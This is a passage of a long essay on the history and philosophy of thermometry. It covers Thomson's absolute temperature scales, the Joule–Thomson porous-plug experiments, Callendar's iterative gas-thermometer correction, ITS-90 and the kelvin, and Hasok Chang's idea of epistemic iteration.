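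Thomson's scale was supposed to be independent of every substance, but in practice it depended on the behaviour of steam. Chang, quoted in NYU's notes, replies that Thomson used steam only to measure absolute temperature, not to define it. A better experiment could therefore correct the numbers without changing what they meant. An air scale can't be corrected in this way, because the behaviour of air defines its temperatures. In 1848, though, the accuracy of Thomson's numbers still depended on the assumption about steam.

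Chang uses the term "operationalization" for this move from an abstract concept to physical measurements, and he divides it into two steps. The first is to imagine a concrete system that fits the abstract one, such as a frictionless cylinder of water and steam. The second is to find real objects that behave enough like the imagined system. Because we could learn the true value only by measuring it, we cannot check a measured value against it, so Chang judges the result by how well these systems correspond.

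### Why Thomson changed his definition

Carnot assumed that a heat engine lets out as much heat as it takes in, just as a waterwheel does with water. In 1848 Thomson agreed, and called the conversion of heat into work "probably impossible", though he added in a footnote that "Mr Joule of Manchester" thought otherwise.

James Joule had used falling weights to turn paddles in a tank of water and measured how much the water warmed. He concluded that a fixed amount of work produces a fixed amount of heat, and that heat can also turn back into work. In a later paper, Thomson credited Joule with working out what follows if heat "is not a substance but a state of motion". By 1851 Thomson was convinced that Joule was right. Some of the heat that enters an engine becomes work, so less heat reaches the cold body than left the hot one.

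This overturned Thomson's figure of 135.7, which assumed that a unit of heat passed undiminished through a hundred steps. A unit of heat is worth about 427 metre-kilogrammes of work, and by the corrected theory an ideal engine working between 100 and 0 °C can convert just under 27 per cent of it, or about 114. Carnot's theorem survived, but it needed a new proof. If one ideal engine were better than another, the pair could move heat from a cold body to a hot one without using any work, which is impossible. In the old proof, the impossible result was that the pair would produce work from nothing.

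Thomson could have kept his first definition by applying it only to very small steps, in which hardly any heat disappears. For such a step he wrote the work as

dW = QμdT,

where Q is the heat taken in, dT is the difference in temperature, and μ is a quantity he called Carnot's function. The first definition amounts to spacing the degrees so that μ is the same everywhere. Joule suggested that on the air thermometer, counted from the zero of air pressure, μ is inversely proportional to the temperature. This seemed to be very nearly true, and in 1854 the two men made it exactly true by definition. They set μ = J/T, where J is the amount of work equivalent to a unit of heat. It follows that

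T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂,

where Q₁ is the heat that a Carnot engine takes in at temperature T₁ and Q₂ is the heat that it gives out at T₂.

For example, an ideal engine that takes in 373.15 units of heat from boiling water gives out 273.15 to melting ice and turns the other 100 into work. The definition fixes only the ratio of the two temperatures, which is about 1.366. If we put 100 degrees between them, melting ice is at 100/0.366, or about 273. If the cold side were at zero, the engine would give out no heat. The new scale is therefore a ratio scale, unlike Thomson's first one.

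Each degree on the first scale corresponds to a rise of about 0.31 per cent on the second, so the first scale follows the logarithm of the second. By this relation, 50 °C should be about 53.9 on the first scale, close to the 53.3 that Thomson had obtained from steam.

Both definitions are absolute in Thomson's sense, and Carnot's theorem gives no reason to prefer either. Theory had made temperature independent of any one substance, but people still had to choose how to space the degrees. Joule and Thomson called the new definition "a more convenient assumption", and it was convenient largely because its numbers nearly matched those of the air thermometer already in use. This choice did less harm than the earlier choice between substances, because anyone can convert between Thomson's two scales with a table of logarithms, while nobody had an exact formula for converting mercury degrees into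 alcohol degrees.

### The porous plug

The second definition also refers to an engine that nobody can build, but it can be connected to a gas thermometer. Imagine an ideal gas whose pressure p and volume v satisfy pv = ct, where c is a constant and t is the gas's own temperature, counted from the point where its pressure would vanish. When it expands at a constant temperature from volume v₀ to v₁, it does work

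W = ct log(v₁/v₀).

The work therefore increases by W/t for each degree on the gas's own scale. By the new definition, it increases by JQ/T for each absolute degree, where Q is the heat the gas takes in as it expands. If all this heat turns into work, then W = JQ, and t and T are equal. An ideal gas thermometer would then show absolute temperature exactly.

The condition that all the heat turns into work was known as Mayer's hypothesis, after the German physician Julius Robert Mayer. Real gases do not quite meet it, because some of the heat goes into pulling the molecules apart. To find out how much heat this takes, Joule and Thomson, in *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion* (1854), forced gas through a porous plug and measured its temperature on either side. For an ideal gas, the two temperatures would be the same.

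A pump drove dried air through a long coil of copper pipe in a water bath, which brought the air to a steady temperature. The air then passed through a boxwood nozzle packed with cotton wool or silk, in one case a rolled-up silk handkerchief. Small changes in pressure made the temperature swing for up to half an hour, so the two men ran the pump for an hour and a half or two hours before recording anything.

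The air came out slightly colder. It cooled by 0.35 °C when the pressure before the plug was about 36 pounds per square inch, and by 1.11 °C when it was about 79 pounds. Atmospheric pressure was a little under 15 pounds, so both results come to about 0.017 °C for each pound of difference across the plug. Carbonic acid (carbon dioxide) cooled nearly five times as much. In a later part of the work, published in 1862, Joule and Thomson found that hydrogen became very slightly warmer.

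This experiment is circular, because the two men used ordinary thermometers to correct ordinary thermometers. But they needed to measure only small differences in temperature, so errors in the thermometers had little effect. If each degree on their thermometers had been 1 per cent too long, the measured cooling of 0.35 °C would have been wrong by less than 0.004 °C.

They combined the cooling with Regnault's data on air to work out what an air thermometer should read at each absolute temperature. These are some of the values in NYU's notes, with both scales measured from the melting point of ice.

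| Absolute temperature | Air thermometer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20.03 | +0.03 |
| 40 | 40.04 | +0.04 |
| 80 | 80.02 | +0.02 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 199.82 | −0.18 |
| 300 | 299.59 | −0.41 |

The air thermometer was off by at most about 0.04 degrees between the fixed points, and by 0.41 degrees at 300. Regnault had picked air because air thermometers agreed with each other, but that agreement could not show that air expands evenly. Now there was reason to think that it very nearly does, though Joule and Thomson had given "evenly" a new meaning, chosen partly to suit air.

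They also calculated the absolute temperature of melting ice as 273.72 degrees, and a second method agreed to within a twentieth of a degree. The modern value is 273.15, so both results were more than half a degree too high. Their agreement was weak evidence because both methods used Regnault's measurements of how much the pressure of air rises between the fixed points.

By 1862 Joule and Thomson had better data on how the cooling changes with temperature. For every drop in pressure of 100 inches of mercury, air cooled by 0.92 °C at the ice point but by only 0.51 °C at about 93 °C. These values fit a simple law in which the cooling is inversely proportional to the square of the absolute temperature. The law fitted carbonic acid less well, predicting a cooling of 2.52 °C at 97.5 °C when they observed 2.14 °C. To derive a complete gas law from these results, they also had to assume that gases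 obey Boyle's law ever more closely as they get hotter. Thomson later decided that this assumption was false.

### Callendar's correction, worked through

Joule and Thomson corrected the air thermometer once and stopped. Strictly, they should have used the corrected temperatures to work out a new correction. NYU's notes describe a method for doing this from 1887, which they credit to Hugh Callendar, an English physicist, and Henri Le Chatelier, a French chemist. It starts from a gas law with a small correction φ:

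pv = (1 − φ)RT

φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³.

R is a constant, p₀ is normal atmospheric pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. The figure 0.001173 comes from experiments of the Joule–Thomson kind. T and φ are each needed to find the other, so Callendar put the air thermometer's reading in place of T, calculated φ, used it to get a better T, and repeated the process.

Suppose an air thermometer reads 50 °C and its air stays at normal atmospheric pressure, so that p/p₀ is 1 and the volume shows the temperature. Suppose also that T₀ is 273.15, the modern value, and that ice and steam are at exactly 0 and 100 on both scales. Let X be pv/R, which is proportional to the volume.

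- In melting ice, φ is 0.001173, so X = 273.15 × (1 − 0.001173) = 272.8296.
- In steam, φ is 0.0004601, so X = 373.15 × (1 − 0.0004601) = 372.9783.
- At a reading of 50, the volume is halfway between these, so X = 322.9040.

The absolute temperature is X/(1 − φ). For the first pass, use the uncorrected reading, 323.15, to calculate φ. This gives φ = 0.0007084 and

T = 322.9040/(1 − 0.0007084) = 323.1329,

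which is 49.983 °C. The first pass has lowered the reading by 0.017 degrees. For the second, calculate φ again from 323.1329. It hardly changes, and T rises by only 0.00004 degrees. A third pass would change nothing that anyone could measure.

The steps shrink so fast because φ is small and depends only weakly on T. Near 50 °C, an error in the temperature used to calculate φ leaves an error about 500 times smaller in the result, so even a very poor starting value has little effect. Starting from 373.15 K, the boiling point of water, would give 49.903 °C on the first pass and 49.983 °C on the second.

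Repeating the calculation removes the error from using an uncorrected temperature to calculate the correction, which resolves one worry about circularity.

But the shrinking steps do not show that the formula for φ is right. If the figure 0.001173 were twice as large, the calculation would settle just as quickly, at 49.966 instead of 49.983. Joule and Thomson's corrections of 1854, though small, were in fact several times too large. Their table for air kept at constant volume lists the thermometer's reading as 0.04 degrees too high at 40 degrees and 0.41 too high at 300. For the same kind of thermometer, Callendar's formula gives an error of about 0.007 at 40 degrees and 0.09 at 300.

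A better test is to correct different gases separately and compare them. Uncorrected nitrogen and carbonic acid thermometers differ by several hundredths of a degree in the middle of the scale. If φ is measured separately for each gas with a porous plug, and the corrected readings agree, this is evidence that the corrections are right. NYU's notes likewise say that the corrections should converge for every gas thermometer, since absolute temperature is not supposed to depend on the gas.

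Chang draws a more radical conclusion, that an abstract concept has no "pre-existing values" for measurements to get closer to. On his view, absolute temperatures came into being when people had successfully operationalized them. A realist will find this hard to accept, because Thomson defined absolute temperature by what an ideal engine would do between any two bodies, and that seems to have been already settled for ice and boiling water in 1700. Chang can reply that no such engine has ever existed, so we know what it would do only through theories that we test on real gases. The disagreement makes little difference to laboratory work, because a realist also has to compare one corrected gas with another.

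### From the gas thermometer to the kelvin

Later in the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann gave temperature a meaning at the level of atoms. In a gas, absolute temperature is proportional to the average energy of motion of the particles. The number that converts one into the other is called the Boltzmann constant, k. (This is not the k in Thomson's steam formula.)

Thermometers that rely directly on such laws are called primary thermometers, and they are very slow. Callendar wrote that only people who had worked with a gas thermometer could realise "the extent of its shortcomings". Machin describes a modern one at Britain's National Physical Laboratory that finds the temperature of argon from the speed of sound in it. It can take a week to measure a single temperature.

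Callendar promoted a practical substitute, a platinum wire whose electrical resistance changes with temperature. In 1899 he proposed an official scale that would use gas thermometers to measure the temperatures of a few fixed points, and platinum thermometers calibrated at those points for everyday measurements. An international conference adopted a scale of this kind in 1927. Platinum thermometers covered −190 to 660 °C, a thermocouple covered 660 to 1,063 °C, and observers determined higher temperatures by measuring the radiation from hot bodies (Machin, 2026, *The emergence of temperature scales*).

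New scales followed in 1948, 1968 and 1990. Each was closer to absolute temperature than the last, so the same object could have a slightly different temperature on each scale. This matters when comparing old weather records with new ones, and Merlone (2026) presents software that converts readings from the earlier scales to the 1990 scale.

On the International Temperature Scale of 1990, water under normal atmospheric pressure boils at about 99.974 °C. The Royal Society committee had tried to make the boiling point reliable so that makers could mark thermometers with it. But from 1954 the size of the degree depended on the triple point of water, so the boiling point had to be measured. Better gas thermometers then showed that it was slightly below 100 °C. Two centuries of improvements to instruments first calibrated with boiling water had made this correction possible.

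ITS-90 still differs slightly from absolute temperature. Machin estimates that the difference is at most around 0.01 °C at low and moderate temperatures. Platinum thermometers that follow all the rules of the scale can also disagree slightly between its fixed points, which metrologists call non-uniqueness. Regnault faced a similar problem, but at the triple point of carbon dioxide (about −57 °C), *Realizations of the triple points of carbon dioxide and sulfur hexafluoride* estimates the resulting uncertainty at less than a ten-thousandth of a degree.

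In 2019 metrologists stopped defining the kelvin by water and gave the Boltzmann constant a fixed value instead. Before the change, they measured the constant as exactly as they could, with the triple point of water still fixed at 273.16 K, so that the new kelvin would match the old. According to slides from BIPM (2026), the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, the conditions set in 2014 required an uncertainty below one part in a million and at least two fundamentally different methods. One method uses the speed of sound in a gas, another uses how a gas responds to an electric field, and a third uses the faint electrical noise that heat produces in a resistor. An error in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The change took a long time, according to the slides, partly "because metrologists are highly conservative", but this caution led to better techniques.

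### Will there be another scale?

The Consultative Committee for Thermometry is the international body responsible for such questions. Its *Strategy Document for Rolling Programme Development from 2025 to 2030+* (2026) calls ITS-90 the backbone of temperature measurement worldwide, but the committee plans to review whether it is still fit for purpose. The committee expects that above the freezing point of silver (about 962 °C), laboratories will increasingly measure absolute temperature directly and stop using ITS-90.

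The Consultative Committee for Thermometry's *Criteria for the establishment of a new International Temperature Scale* (2026), a draft recommendation for the May meeting, lists what should happen before anyone replaces ITS-90, the current scale. Below 400 K (127 °C), several kinds of gas thermometer have recently measured how far ITS-90 is from absolute temperature. Above that, accurate measurements are still scarce. The draft calls for new ones by at least two fundamentally different methods, up to the freezing point of silver, and for a study of whether a new scale would be worth its cost.

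It also calls for a substitute for the triple point of mercury, one of the fixed points of ITS-90. The triple point of carbon dioxide is a strong candidate. In *Realizations of the triple points*, sealed cells made six years apart, with gas from different suppliers, reproduced it to about a ten-thousandth of a degree. Metrologists still have to agree on the temperature to assign to it.

Other work could make a new scale unnecessary. Gavioso et al. (2026) describe a blind international comparison in which laboratories calibrate resistance thermometers against primary gas thermometers between 4 and 300 K, without going through ITS-90. According to BIPM's *Highlights of the WG-CTh since 2024*, a report from the committee's working group on contact thermometry, this comparison is nearly complete, and four laboratories have developed new acoustic gas thermometers for temperatures up to 700 or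 1,300 K.

The draft's last step is to survey how many national laboratories can do primary thermometry. If only a few can, the committee would regard that as a reason to introduce a new scale.

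## What is epistemic iteration, and what does it justify?

Throughout this history, people improved thermometers without discarding the old ones and starting again. Makers marked the first reliable scales using boiling water, and later thermometers, with scales derived from those, showed that water boils slightly below 100 °C. Chang calls this approach epistemic iteration ("epistemic" means "having to do with knowledge"). In a passage quoted in NYU's notes, he defines it as a process that creates "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one", to better achieve certain epistemic goals. The definition does not require the first stage to be true, or even well supported.

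Chang explains in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* that he thought of epistemic iteration while stuck on the circular problem that the first thermometer makers had faced. He proposed that people can adopt a doubtful thermometer as a provisional standard, use it to investigate heat, and, if they are lucky, learn something that lets them correct it.

### The hand and the thermoscope

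The bowl of lukewarm water is a small but complete case. When their two hands disagree about it, people believe the thermoscope.

We can use the thermoscope to correct touch here even though we first trusted it because it agreed with touch. The two agreed in a great many cases, and the bowl casts doubt on only a few of them. Fire still feels hotter than snow. Even without the thermoscope, anyone who thinks the water has a single temperature has to reject the sensation in at least one hand.

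Caves are a harder case because touch is consistent there. Every year, a deep cave feels warmer in winter than in summer. Isaac (2019) mentions in *Epistemic loops and measurement realism* that thermoscopes show the reverse. People trusted the instrument over touch well before they could explain why touch was wrong. In 1846 the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber, whose work Christensen (2014) describes in *Making Sense of Temperature in Early Psychophysics*, offered an explanation. Weber held that the body registers changes from the skin's own temperature, which acts as a zero point, while a thermometer registers the heat of its mercury. A visitor who walks into a cave in July therefore has a high zero point, like a hand fresh from hot water, so the cave feels cold.

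Chang calls the rule behind these choices the principle of respect. Instrument makers treat sensation as the prior standard, without giving it "unconditional authority". They start from sensation because they have nothing better, and they don't have to prove that it is reliable.

Under the principle, the new standard must agree "sufficiently" with the old one, but Chang doesn't give a figure. He says the word expresses an intention to respect the old standard as far as is plausible, and reasonable people could disagree about how far that is. Elgin, in *Iterative Explication*, which builds on Chang's account, argues that any chain of improvements needs a criterion for "better than". People must be able to apply the criterion in practice, and it must give the same verdict when they apply it again or when someone else does. Its verdicts should also be plausible given what people already believe.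 The thermoscope beats the hand by this test, since two people can agree on its reading even if one of them has a fever. Elgin allows the criterion to start out crude, provided that people can improve it. For example, Regnault could ask whether two thermometers agreed to a tenth of a degree, which would have meant nothing to someone comparing a thermoscope with his hands.

### Enrichment and self-correction

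Chang distinguishes two kinds of progress. In the first, enrichment, people refine an earlier system without contradicting it. For example, putting numbers on a thermoscope keeps the order of hotter and colder and adds information about the size of differences. Chang also gives an everyday example, in which a town has only one bridge. When the town grows and its streets need names, people call the street that crosses the bridge Bridge Street. When the town builds more bridges, they call the old one Bridge Street Bridge. The name sounds circular, but each step was sensible and didn't contradict an earlier one.

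In self-correction, people start from a system and end up changing its content. Chang compares this to his scratched glasses, which help him see well enough to find the scratches on them. That works only because the scratches don't blur his view too badly. In Siberia, by contrast, Gmelin judged whether the cold could freeze mercury by reading a thermometer whose own mercury had frozen, and this fault kept him from seeing the evidence that it had.

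NYU's notes describe a case from Fahrenheit, who wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids. The vessel distorted the result by warming or cooling the liquids. It wouldn't have done so if it had started at the temperature of the mixture, but that was what he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that reading and repeating the experiment.

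Suppose that the liquids start at 0 and 100 degrees and would settle at 60 by themselves, and that the vessel accounts for a sixth of the total heat capacity. If the vessel starts at 50, the mixture comes out at

(5 × 60 + 50) / 6 = 58.3.

With the vessel at 58.3, the next mixture comes out at 59.7, and the one after that at 59.95. Each round cuts the vessel's error to a sixth.

This works even if the thermometer has badly spaced degrees, because the vessel stops affecting the mixture once the two are equally hot, and even a thermoscope can show when that happens. But the final 60 is still only a reading on that particular thermometer, since iteration has removed the error due to the vessel but not the thermometer's own errors.

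### How it differs from iteration in mathematics

Chang took the word "iteration" from mathematics, where Newton's method is a standard example. To find a number x at which some function f(x) equals zero, one guesses a value and improves it with the formula

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − f(xₙ)/f′(xₙ),

where f′ is the slope of the function. To find the square root of 2, take f(x) = x² − 2 and guess 1. The formula gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216. Anyone can check the last figure by squaring it, which gives 2 to within a hundred-thousandth.

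Thermometry lacks two advantages of computing the square root of 2 by Newton's method: the answer is fixed before the first guess, and one formula produces every later estimate. Chang says on The HPS Podcast that epistemic iteration has no fixed procedure for every stage. The step from the hand to the thermoscope doesn't show how to get from the thermoscope to a numbered scale. He admits that he has left this part vague and would like somebody to work it out. Callendar's correction of the gas thermometer most resembles Newton's method, since it applies one formula repeatedly, but even there Chang denies that absolute temperature already had values to be found.

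We can see the practical difference without going as far as he does. We cannot check a thermometer reading the way we can check a square root, by squaring it. When successive corrections to a thermometer get smaller, we can observe only that its readings have settled down.

Newton's method can also go wrong, and some of its failures have parallels in science. With a poor first guess, it may never converge. A first guess of −1 leads just as smoothly to −1.414216, which is near the negative square root of 2. The result can therefore depend on the first guess, even when every step is correct.

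### Foundationalism and coherentism

If nobody can compare a thermometer with the true temperature, what justifies believing it? A foundationalist answers that some beliefs justify themselves and that all the others rest on them. Sensation is the obvious candidate for a foundation in thermometry, but people trust the thermoscope over sensation when the two disagree, which is hard to reconcile with treating sensation as the foundation.

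Another candidate is a definition, since a definition can't be mistaken. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, gives Hans Reichenbach's example, the statement that a measuring rod keeps its length when moved. A force that stretched everything equally would be undetectable, so Reichenbach thought no experiment could confirm the statement. He took it to be a rule for using the word "length", neither true nor false. Ernst Mach had already made a similar claim about thermometers, that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose a standard. Tal replies that experiments guided such choices. If people could choose the definition freely, Regnault would not have needed to do his experiments.

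Coherentists hold that no belief justifies itself, and that beliefs are justified by belonging to a system whose parts support one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, hardly anyone defends a version that allows arguing in a circle. Most coherentists deny that justification passes in a line from one belief to the next, and instead assess the system as a whole.

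They usually borrow an image from Otto Neurath, who compared our beliefs to a ship at sea. The sailors have to rebuild the ship bit by bit while staying afloat, and can never take it all apart and start from scratch (University of Southampton, *Justification*). Thermometry is not unusual in this respect. Norton (2020), in *Coherentism and the Material Theory of Induction*, holds that scientific evidence generally does not form a hierarchy, and that its relations of support can run in circles.

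However, coherence is fairly easy to achieve, and even a false theory can have it, as Laplace's theory of caloric did. Chang recommends coherentism as "a philosophy of progress, rather than justification", and does not try to show that a coherent system must be true. People can adopt a system while suspecting that it has faults, so they need to defend only the next change to it, not the whole system.

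Chang counts a change as progress if it improves any quality generally recognised as an epistemic virtue. NYU's notes include Thomas Kuhn's list of such virtues: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Chang leaves out truth because, he says, it may be the ultimate aim of science, but nobody can use it as a criterion without being able to check how close they have come to it.

These virtues can conflict. Dalton's temperature scale simplified some laws but complicated another, and there is no rule for deciding which laws matter more. Chang accepts this and calls his position "pluralistic traditionalism". On this view, every inquiry has to begin within some tradition, but people may leave it, accept only part of it, or develop it in several directions at once. That seems right as an account of how physicists behaved, but it is less helpful to someone who has two rival scales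 and wants to know which is wrong.

### Can instruments agree on an error?

Agreement between instruments is not always evidence that they are right. Two thermometers with the same fixed points must agree at those points, so only their readings in between test them. Instruments can also share a fault, as two rivals to Wedgwood's pyrometer presumably did when they nearly agreed on a melting point for soft iron that was far too high.

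A subtler danger is that selecting instruments for their agreement can favour those that share an error. Isaac discusses Tal's study of Coordinated Universal Time, the world's official time. Timekeepers calculate it afterwards as an average over many atomic clocks, giving more weight to those that have agreed best with earlier averages. If nine clocks out of ten had the same hidden fault and gained a microsecond a day, the accurate tenth clock would appear faulty and lose weight. The average would then become steadier but less accurate.

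Tal concludes that the stability of official time is knowledge about how instruments behave, and that it is a "conceptual mistake" to try to separate the human contribution from nature's. Isaac disagrees, because timekeepers also check their clocks against caesium atoms, which physicists have measured in many independent ways. And once people agree to record results as numbers, they give up some freedom to adjust them. A zoologist can redefine "rodent" to include the guinea pig, but if two clocks differ by a microsecond, redefining "clock" won't make them agree.

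Isaac's best example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a fixed quantity of a substance called a mole. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin calculated it from Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan calculated it from the electric charge on oil drops, where Brownian motion interfered with his measurements. Other physicists used the blue of the sky and the glow of hot bodies, and the results agreed. Millikan had the number to four significant figures by 1911, and physicists had it to at least nine by 2014. None of these methods assumed the answer, and they had so little in common that the same error was unlikely to affect them all. They did all assume that matter is made of particles, so Isaac treats their agreement as stronger evidence for the number than for that picture of matter.

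He concludes that successful measurement gives real knowledge of stable points in the world and of the distances between them, and that this knowledge will outlast any theory. The claim about stable points is persuasive, but the claim about distances is too strong for temperature. Thomson's two absolute scales agree on which things are equally hot, but 50 °C is halfway between water's freezing and boiling points on one scale and about 53 per cent of the way on the other. Thermometers that agree on one scale will also agree on the other, so their agreement can't show which spacing is real.

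### Agreement as evidence of a common cause

Chang treats agreement itself as the mark of a good standard. Agreement can instead be taken as evidence of a common underlying property. Fire feels hot, melts ice, makes alcohol climb in a tube and raises the pressure of air in a bulb. These effects have little in common, yet they come and go together, which suggests that one property lies behind them. People then look for the property with the simplest and most dependable relation to as many of the effects as possible, and call it "temperature". On this reading, coherence matters only because it would be a strange coincidence if the instruments agreed while responding to unrelated things. Isaac notes that the philosopher Wesley Salmon used an argument of this form for the existence of atoms.

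This reading is largely compatible with Chang's history, and it better explains why some kinds of agreement are stronger evidence than others. A hundred mercury thermometers from one glassblower will agree with each other whatever they respond to, so the hundredth adds almost no evidence. Agreement between Pouillet's three very different kinds of thermometer was much stronger evidence. Agreement also counts for more when it holds over a wide range of conditions.

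But agreement among even very different instruments can't establish that they all respond to a single property, because two properties may rise and fall together in every situation anyone has tried. Someone who only ever warms water in a pan, for example, will see the temperature rise whenever she adds heat. Melting ice separates the two, because it absorbs heat while the thermometer reading stays the same. *The Problem of Coordination* credits thermometry with helping physicists tell heat and temperature apart. Thermometers could do this only when somebody used them in a situation where the two didn't change together.

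Physicists made the same kind of mistake about time, and it lasted much longer. Van Fraassen gives the example in *Let's Take the Metaphysical Bull by the Horns*. Classical physicists assumed that good clocks anywhere would agree on how long a journey lasted, and clocks did agree, to the accuracy anyone could reach. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, good clocks that move fast enough relative to one another give different answers, though none is faulty. The duration that everybody had assumed was the same for all observers turned out not to exist, and physicists replaced it with the interval in space-time. Building clocks on different principles would not have exposed the mistake, because pendulums, springs and quartz crystals all agree at low speeds.

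When two methods disagree, one of them may be inaccurate, or they may be measuring different things, and we can't tell which from the readings alone. Regnault could attribute the disagreement to the mercury thermometer because he assumed that the bath had only one temperature and because he had a good explanation, the uneven expansion of glass.

### Fixing the quantity and the measurement together

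*The Problem of Coordination* sets out two questions that van Fraassen asks about any quantity. For temperature, the questions are what temperature is and what counts as measuring it. It seems we can't answer either one without first answering the other.

According to Tal, van Fraassen thinks we can see how people escape this circle from two positions. Looking back from today, "from above", we can use modern theory to say what temperature is and explain why a gas thermometer measures it and where the early instruments went wrong. Looking "from within", we follow people who lacked this theory as they adjusted both their idea of temperature and their instruments. The Florentine makers took temperature to be whatever went up in summer. For Regnault it was a property with a single value in each situation, and for Thomson it was a ratio of heats in an ideal engine. Tal says the circle is not vicious,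 because each round brings theory and instruments into better agreement. It looks vicious only to someone who insists on starting without assumptions.

Van Fraassen gives a more exact account, in which quantity words refer to parts of theoretical models and only indirectly to anything in nature. His example is the mass of the air flowing into a car engine, which the engine's electronics need as an input. One kind of sensor uses the air's effect on a hot wire, and another uses the way the air turns a small vane. It takes the equations of a model of flowing gas to connect the two, since nothing about a wire and a vane suggests that they measure the same thing. People can check whether the two signals are consistent, at any level of precision.

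Van Fraassen adopts the mathematician Hermann Weyl's requirement that a theory offer some way, at least in principle, to determine each of its quantities from observations, and that all such ways give the same result. If the results differ, "there is no such quantity". When a quantity meets the requirement, van Fraassen thinks there is no further question whether the word for it also names something in the world.

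A realist thinks that temperature had its structure before anybody measured it, and that a measurement succeeds by getting that structure right. Agreement between measurements is evidence of success, but not what success consists in. The realist can therefore say that a perfectly coherent practice might still be wrong, and can explain why some attempts at measurement converge while others never do. A coherentist can record that air thermometers agreed with one another and that sulphurous acid thermometers did not agree with them, but has less to say about why the air thermometers agreed.

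In the laboratory, a realist still has to work by comparing instruments with each other. But she can treat the existence of a single quantity as a working assumption, which she keeps while the results converge and reconsiders when they stop converging. Regnault worked in much this way. This kind of realism adds little risk, and it gives people a reason to keep testing instruments that already agree.

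### How Chang now puts it

Chang later extended the idea to all inquiry, saying on The HPS Podcast that it starts from where the inquirers stand, on a "provisional" foundation. His book *Realism for Realistic People* borrows an image from Charles Sanders Peirce, who described inquiry as "walking upon a bog" rather than standing on bedrock. Peirce said that inquirers stay on ground that seems to hold until it begins to give way.

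He now applies the idea beyond thermometers. Makers of the first electron microscopes had to show that their images matched those of good light microscopes before they could claim to see what light microscopes could not. Concepts change in this way too. Atoms were defined as indivisible, but physicists who started from that definition later learned to divide them.

Chang uses "convergence" to mean stability, "something we can build something else on", and doesn't claim that people converge on the absolute truth. Psychiatrists once asked him whether their shifting diagnostic categories might become stable without being the best available. He answered that this could well happen, and that stability is still worth having. Some realists have told him that a process that doesn't reach the truth is not very exciting. He regards this as part of a larger dispute about realism.

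Chang has also changed what he means by coherence. In *Realism for Realistic People*, it is a property of what people do, in science or in daily life, and he calls it operational coherence. Dewulf (2026), in *Chang's Hermeneutic Operational Coherence*, reads this as each person's own evaluation of their activities, and argues that the notion's ambiguity causes trouble for the whole theory. Gmelin's case illustrates the danger of relying on a person's own evaluation, since his readings made good sense to him.

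Chang worries that he may see iteration everywhere because it is the concept he has at hand. He also says that iteration can reach a dead end, as he thinks alchemy did when its aim was to make gold, and that people must then start again from somewhere else. If both thermometry and alchemy are examples of iteration, then iteration does not guarantee that a science will progress. It explains why it was reasonable to begin with a tube of alcohol before anyone could show that it was reliable. People could only find out by trying whether the alcohol would return to the same mark on the glass.

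## When did temperature become a quantity, and has another science repeated the success?

A thermometer can give the same reading every time it is at the same temperature and still have unequal degrees. Historians disagree about when people first had good reason to treat a rise from 10 to 20 degrees as equal to a rise from 50 to 60. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to copy thermometry in another field, because it affects how much theory they would need first.

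Some people distinguished thermoscopes from thermometers early. According to the entry "Thermometer" in Charles Hutton's mathematical dictionary, the German philosopher Christian Wolff thought that the instruments called thermometers were really thermoscopes. In 1714 Wolff published a report on some of Fahrenheit's instruments that agreed with one another, but their agreement did not show that every degree on their scales marked the same change in temperature.

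### Joseph Black separates heat from temperature

David Sherry argues in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* that the work of Joseph Black, a Scottish chemist, made the thermometer distinguishable from the thermoscope around 1760. According to *Eighteenth-Century Development of Temperature Scales*, people before Black generally thought that a thermometer measured the quantity of heat in a body. Black showed that temperature and quantity of heat are different.

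One of Black's arguments, in lectures published after his death, uses a mixture of water at 100 °F and an equal volume of mercury at 150 °F. If equal volumes needed equal heat to warm by one degree, the mixture would settle at 125 °F, but Black gives the result as 120 °F. (Modern figures put it nearer 116 °F, which strengthens the argument.) By Black's figures, the mercury cools by 30 degrees and the water warms by 20. Since the heat that left the mercury went into the water, a given amount of heat changes the temperature of mercury one and a half times as much as that of the same volume of water. Black concluded that substances differ in their capacity for heat.

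He also hung two similar glass globes in a large room at about 47 °F. One held ice that was just beginning to melt, and the other held the same weight of water at 33 °F. The water warmed by 7 degrees in half an hour. The ice took ten and a half hours, or 21 half-hours, to melt and reach the same 40 °F. If heat entered both globes at the same rate, the ice had taken in enough to warm that weight of water by

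21 × 7 = 147 degrees.

Its temperature had risen by only 8 degrees. The other 139 degrees' worth of heat had melted the ice without changing the thermometer reading. Black called this latent heat, and the modern figure is about 143 degrees.

Both calculations compare differences between readings, which would be pointless if the readings gave only an order. The squared scale, T = 100u², shows what goes wrong when the degrees are badly spaced. When equal weights of water at 0 and 100 °C are mixed, an ordinary mercury thermometer reads close to 50, but the squared scale gives 25. The hot water seems to have cooled by 75 degrees and the cold water to have warmed by 25, as if hot water had only a third of the heat capacity of cold. If the water starts at 50 and 100 °C instead, the squared readings are 25 and 100 before mixing and about 56 after, so the hot water seems to have about seven tenths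 of the heat capacity of the cold. On the ordinary scale, a single heat capacity for water works well in both mixtures and in any other.

This does not remove the circularity that De Luc faced. A stubborn person could keep the squared scale by saying that water's capacity for heat varies in a complicated way, and as late as 1808 Dalton thought the mercury thermometer might be off by 12 degrees at its midpoint. Black's achievement was to put temperature differences into a law that made predictions about many substances and could have been proved wrong. Cristian Larroulet Philippi draws the same lesson from Sherry and Chang in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*. No single test showed that temperature was a quantity. People adopted the idea as a working hypothesis, and became more confident in it as they related temperature to other quantities, protected their instruments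 from interference and made successful predictions.

### Fahrenheit, Thomson and the word "temperature"

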